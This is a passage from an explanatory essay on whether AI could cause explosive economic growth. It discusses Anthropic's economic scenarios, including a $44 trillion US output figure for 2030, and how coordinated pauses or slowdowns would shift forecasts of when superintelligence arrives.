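In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments over whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or roughly 30% a year, often called explosive growth. They found three main reasons to expect it. First, companies can build more AI workers, but investors can't quickly produce more people. Second, the AI workforce could grow very fast. Third, automating many jobs quickly would sharply raise output.

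Explosive growth requires robots and chips that are cheap as well as capable, as a hypothetical economy illustrates. Suppose all its machines, including AI workers and robots, are worth three times its yearly output, and it reinvests 30% of that output. Its stock of machines then grows by 10% a year, before allowing for wear. If output grows at the same rate, that is far above normal growth but only a third of the 30% that counts as explosive. To reach 30%, the economy would have to reinvest 90% of its output, or its machines would have to cost a third as much for what they produce.

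Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. The main uncertainties were how strictly governments would regulate AI, how serious physical bottlenecks would be, how valuable superhuman abilities would be, and how quickly automation would happen.

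### The $44 trillion scenario

In his Bangkok lecture, Clark said that the singularity had begun and that US output could reach about $44 trillion by 2030. Asianet Newsable gives current output as $30.77 trillion, so output would have to rise 43%, or a little over 9% a year for four years. Clark admitted that the figure "sounds very outlandish", according to Report.az.

Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* traces the $44 trillion figure to the most extreme of three scenarios Anthropic published in September. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind the scenarios, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the results in 2025 dollars.

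| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital's share of income | 40.6% | 43.9% | 54.8% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Stock of ideas compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

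In the scenario, output rises by 40% in only three and a half years, from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, or about 10% a year on average. Without AI, output would be about $33.5 trillion, so AI accounts for nearly $11 trillion of the total.

The extreme scenario assumes that by 2030 AI can do half of all tasks in the economy and that employers use it for 60% of those, or 30% of all tasks. AI more than doubles productivity on each of these tasks and does 90% of them without a person. Anthropic says this would probably require recursively self-improving AI. Korinek and colleagues don't model whether AI will improve itself. They include the benefits of self-improvement in the productivity they assume, so the $44 trillion figure isn't evidence that it will happen.

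The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where AI adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030. Nearly all the growth in the model comes from doing existing work more cheaply and from installing more machines. Clark, by contrast, described a future in which AI speeds up all of science, and said that growth on this scale would require new industries and inventions.

Korinek and colleagues use the same kind of equation for research as MacAskill and Moorhouse, but with very different numbers. In their model, research receives a nearly fixed share of output, so AI raises the resources for research by about a third rather than ten-million-fold. The extra discoveries also take decades to build up. They say that physical tasks hold research back, that their estimate is probably a lower bound, and that the model cannot produce a singularity. Anthropic reports that more than one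 outside economist thought the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technology.

The scenario also requires a great deal of construction, since by 2030 the country has 56% more capital than it would have had without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors supply 3% more capital when the return on it rises by 1%. Output would be about $41 trillion if they supplied only 1% more, and about $48 trillion if they supplied as much as was needed without a higher return. The model does not include robots that could speed up construction.

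Slow adoption would make an even bigger difference. Suppose AI had all the abilities in the extreme scenario but employers used it for 20% of the tasks it could do instead of 60%. Output per worker would then be about 12% higher than without AI under the model's formulas, compared with about 45% in the original scenario, before allowing for unemployment. Clark's lecture figure depends on AI spreading through the economy very soon, although he had told NPR a month earlier that it would spread slowly.

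Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) also points out that the model doesn't account for who would buy all this output. In the extreme scenario, nearly 18% of knowledge workers are unemployed and would presumably spend less. Investment and government payments could replace their spending, but the model includes neither a fall in demand nor a policy to prevent one.

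Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to the scenarios, and some economists who reviewed the extreme scenario considered it a thought experiment. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on. An early answer seems unlikely, because almost all the difference between the model's scenarios appears after 2027.

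US output last grew by more than 15% a year from 1941 to 1943, when the country was mobilising for war. During the 1990s technology boom, growth peaked at 4.7% in 1999. A rate of 15% is about half of what counts as explosive growth. The next table shows when output would be ten times as large if growth jumped to a given rate when superintelligence arrived at the start of 2034.

| Yearly growth | Example | Time to double | Output reaches ten times its 2034 level |
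|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | US economy without AI | 35 years | 2150 |
| 4.7% | US economy in 1999 | 15 years | 2084 |
| About 15% | Last year of the extreme scenario | 4.5 years | End of 2048 |
| 30% | Explosive growth | 2.6 years | 2042 |
| 100% | Marta's economy, which doubles within a year | 1 year | 2037 |

A tenfold larger economy is an arbitrary threshold, and no economy would jump to these growth rates immediately. But the table shows that even explosive growth would take almost nine years to reach it. People who date the singularity by its effects on ordinary life could therefore accept that superintelligence will arrive in 2034 and still reasonably choose a date in the 2040s.

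### Deliberate slowing

Most model-based forecasts assume that nobody deliberately holds AI back. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that the leading companies work out a coordinated way to pause advanced AI development, as KSAT's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026) reports. The following month, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva compared AI to a racing car that might leave the track and hit people. Clark replied that it was more like racing at night, perhaps without brakes, and added that work on rules for AI was under way.

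The training pauses of 2026 have little effect on a forecast for the 2030s. A company that stops for a few weeks delays its own next model by a few weeks, and the whole field by less if a competitor is close behind. A pause has to cover all the leading developers to delay a singularity much, which is why Anthropic wants coordination.

Even a general pause can delay progress by less time than it lasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power used for training grows 4.5-fold a year, while better methods cut the amount needed to a third each year. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounts for about 58% of this combined progress and better methods for the other 42%. If researchers stopped for two years but companies kept buying chips at the old rate, they could train much larger models as soon as the pause ended. They would have lost only the progress from better methods,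 equivalent to about ten months. This assumes that companies would keep buying chips they were not allowed to use for training, which their investors might not permit.

Suppose Marta expects superintelligence at the start of 2034 if nothing slows AI development. Suppose also that a slowdown begins at the start of 2027, when seven years of progress remain.

| What happens from the start of 2027 | Superintelligence arrives |
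|---|---|
| All developers stop for six months | Mid-2034 |
| All developers stop for two years but keep buying chips | Late 2034 |
| All developers stop for two years and buy no chips | 2036 |
| Progress continues at two-thirds of its normal speed | Mid-2037 |
| Progress continues at half its normal speed | 2041 |
| Progress continues at 39% of its normal speed | 2045 |

A short pause barely changes when superintelligence arrives, but a lasting reduction in speed can delay it by many years. To delay it from 2034 to 2045, governments would have to hold progress to 39% of its normal speed for eighteen years. They would have to enforce this in every country able to build advanced AI, even as better software reduced the number of chips needed to build it. A slowdown that began just before AI took over its own research might not have to last as long to be useful, but governments would have to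 recognise when that was about to happen. Clark told his audience in Bangkok that they had "a small number of years" to act.

Pressure for a slowdown might grow once AI starts to affect jobs. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, said at the same meetings that technology, like trade, benefits the economy overall but causes a backlash if nobody helps the people who lose out. In the extreme scenario, governments would have to transfer about 9% of output to keep knowledge workers' income at the level it would have had without AI. That is roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, and Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for transfers on this scale in response to new technology. Without them, voters would have a strong reason to demand limits on AI, and the faster AI advanced, the stronger that demand would be.

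Nobody can put a reliable probability on such limits, but a forecaster can calculate how much they would change a forecast. Suppose she gives a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2034, assuming no major slowdown. If she then allows a 25% chance of a slowdown that delays superintelligence past 2045, her 50% falls to 37.5%.
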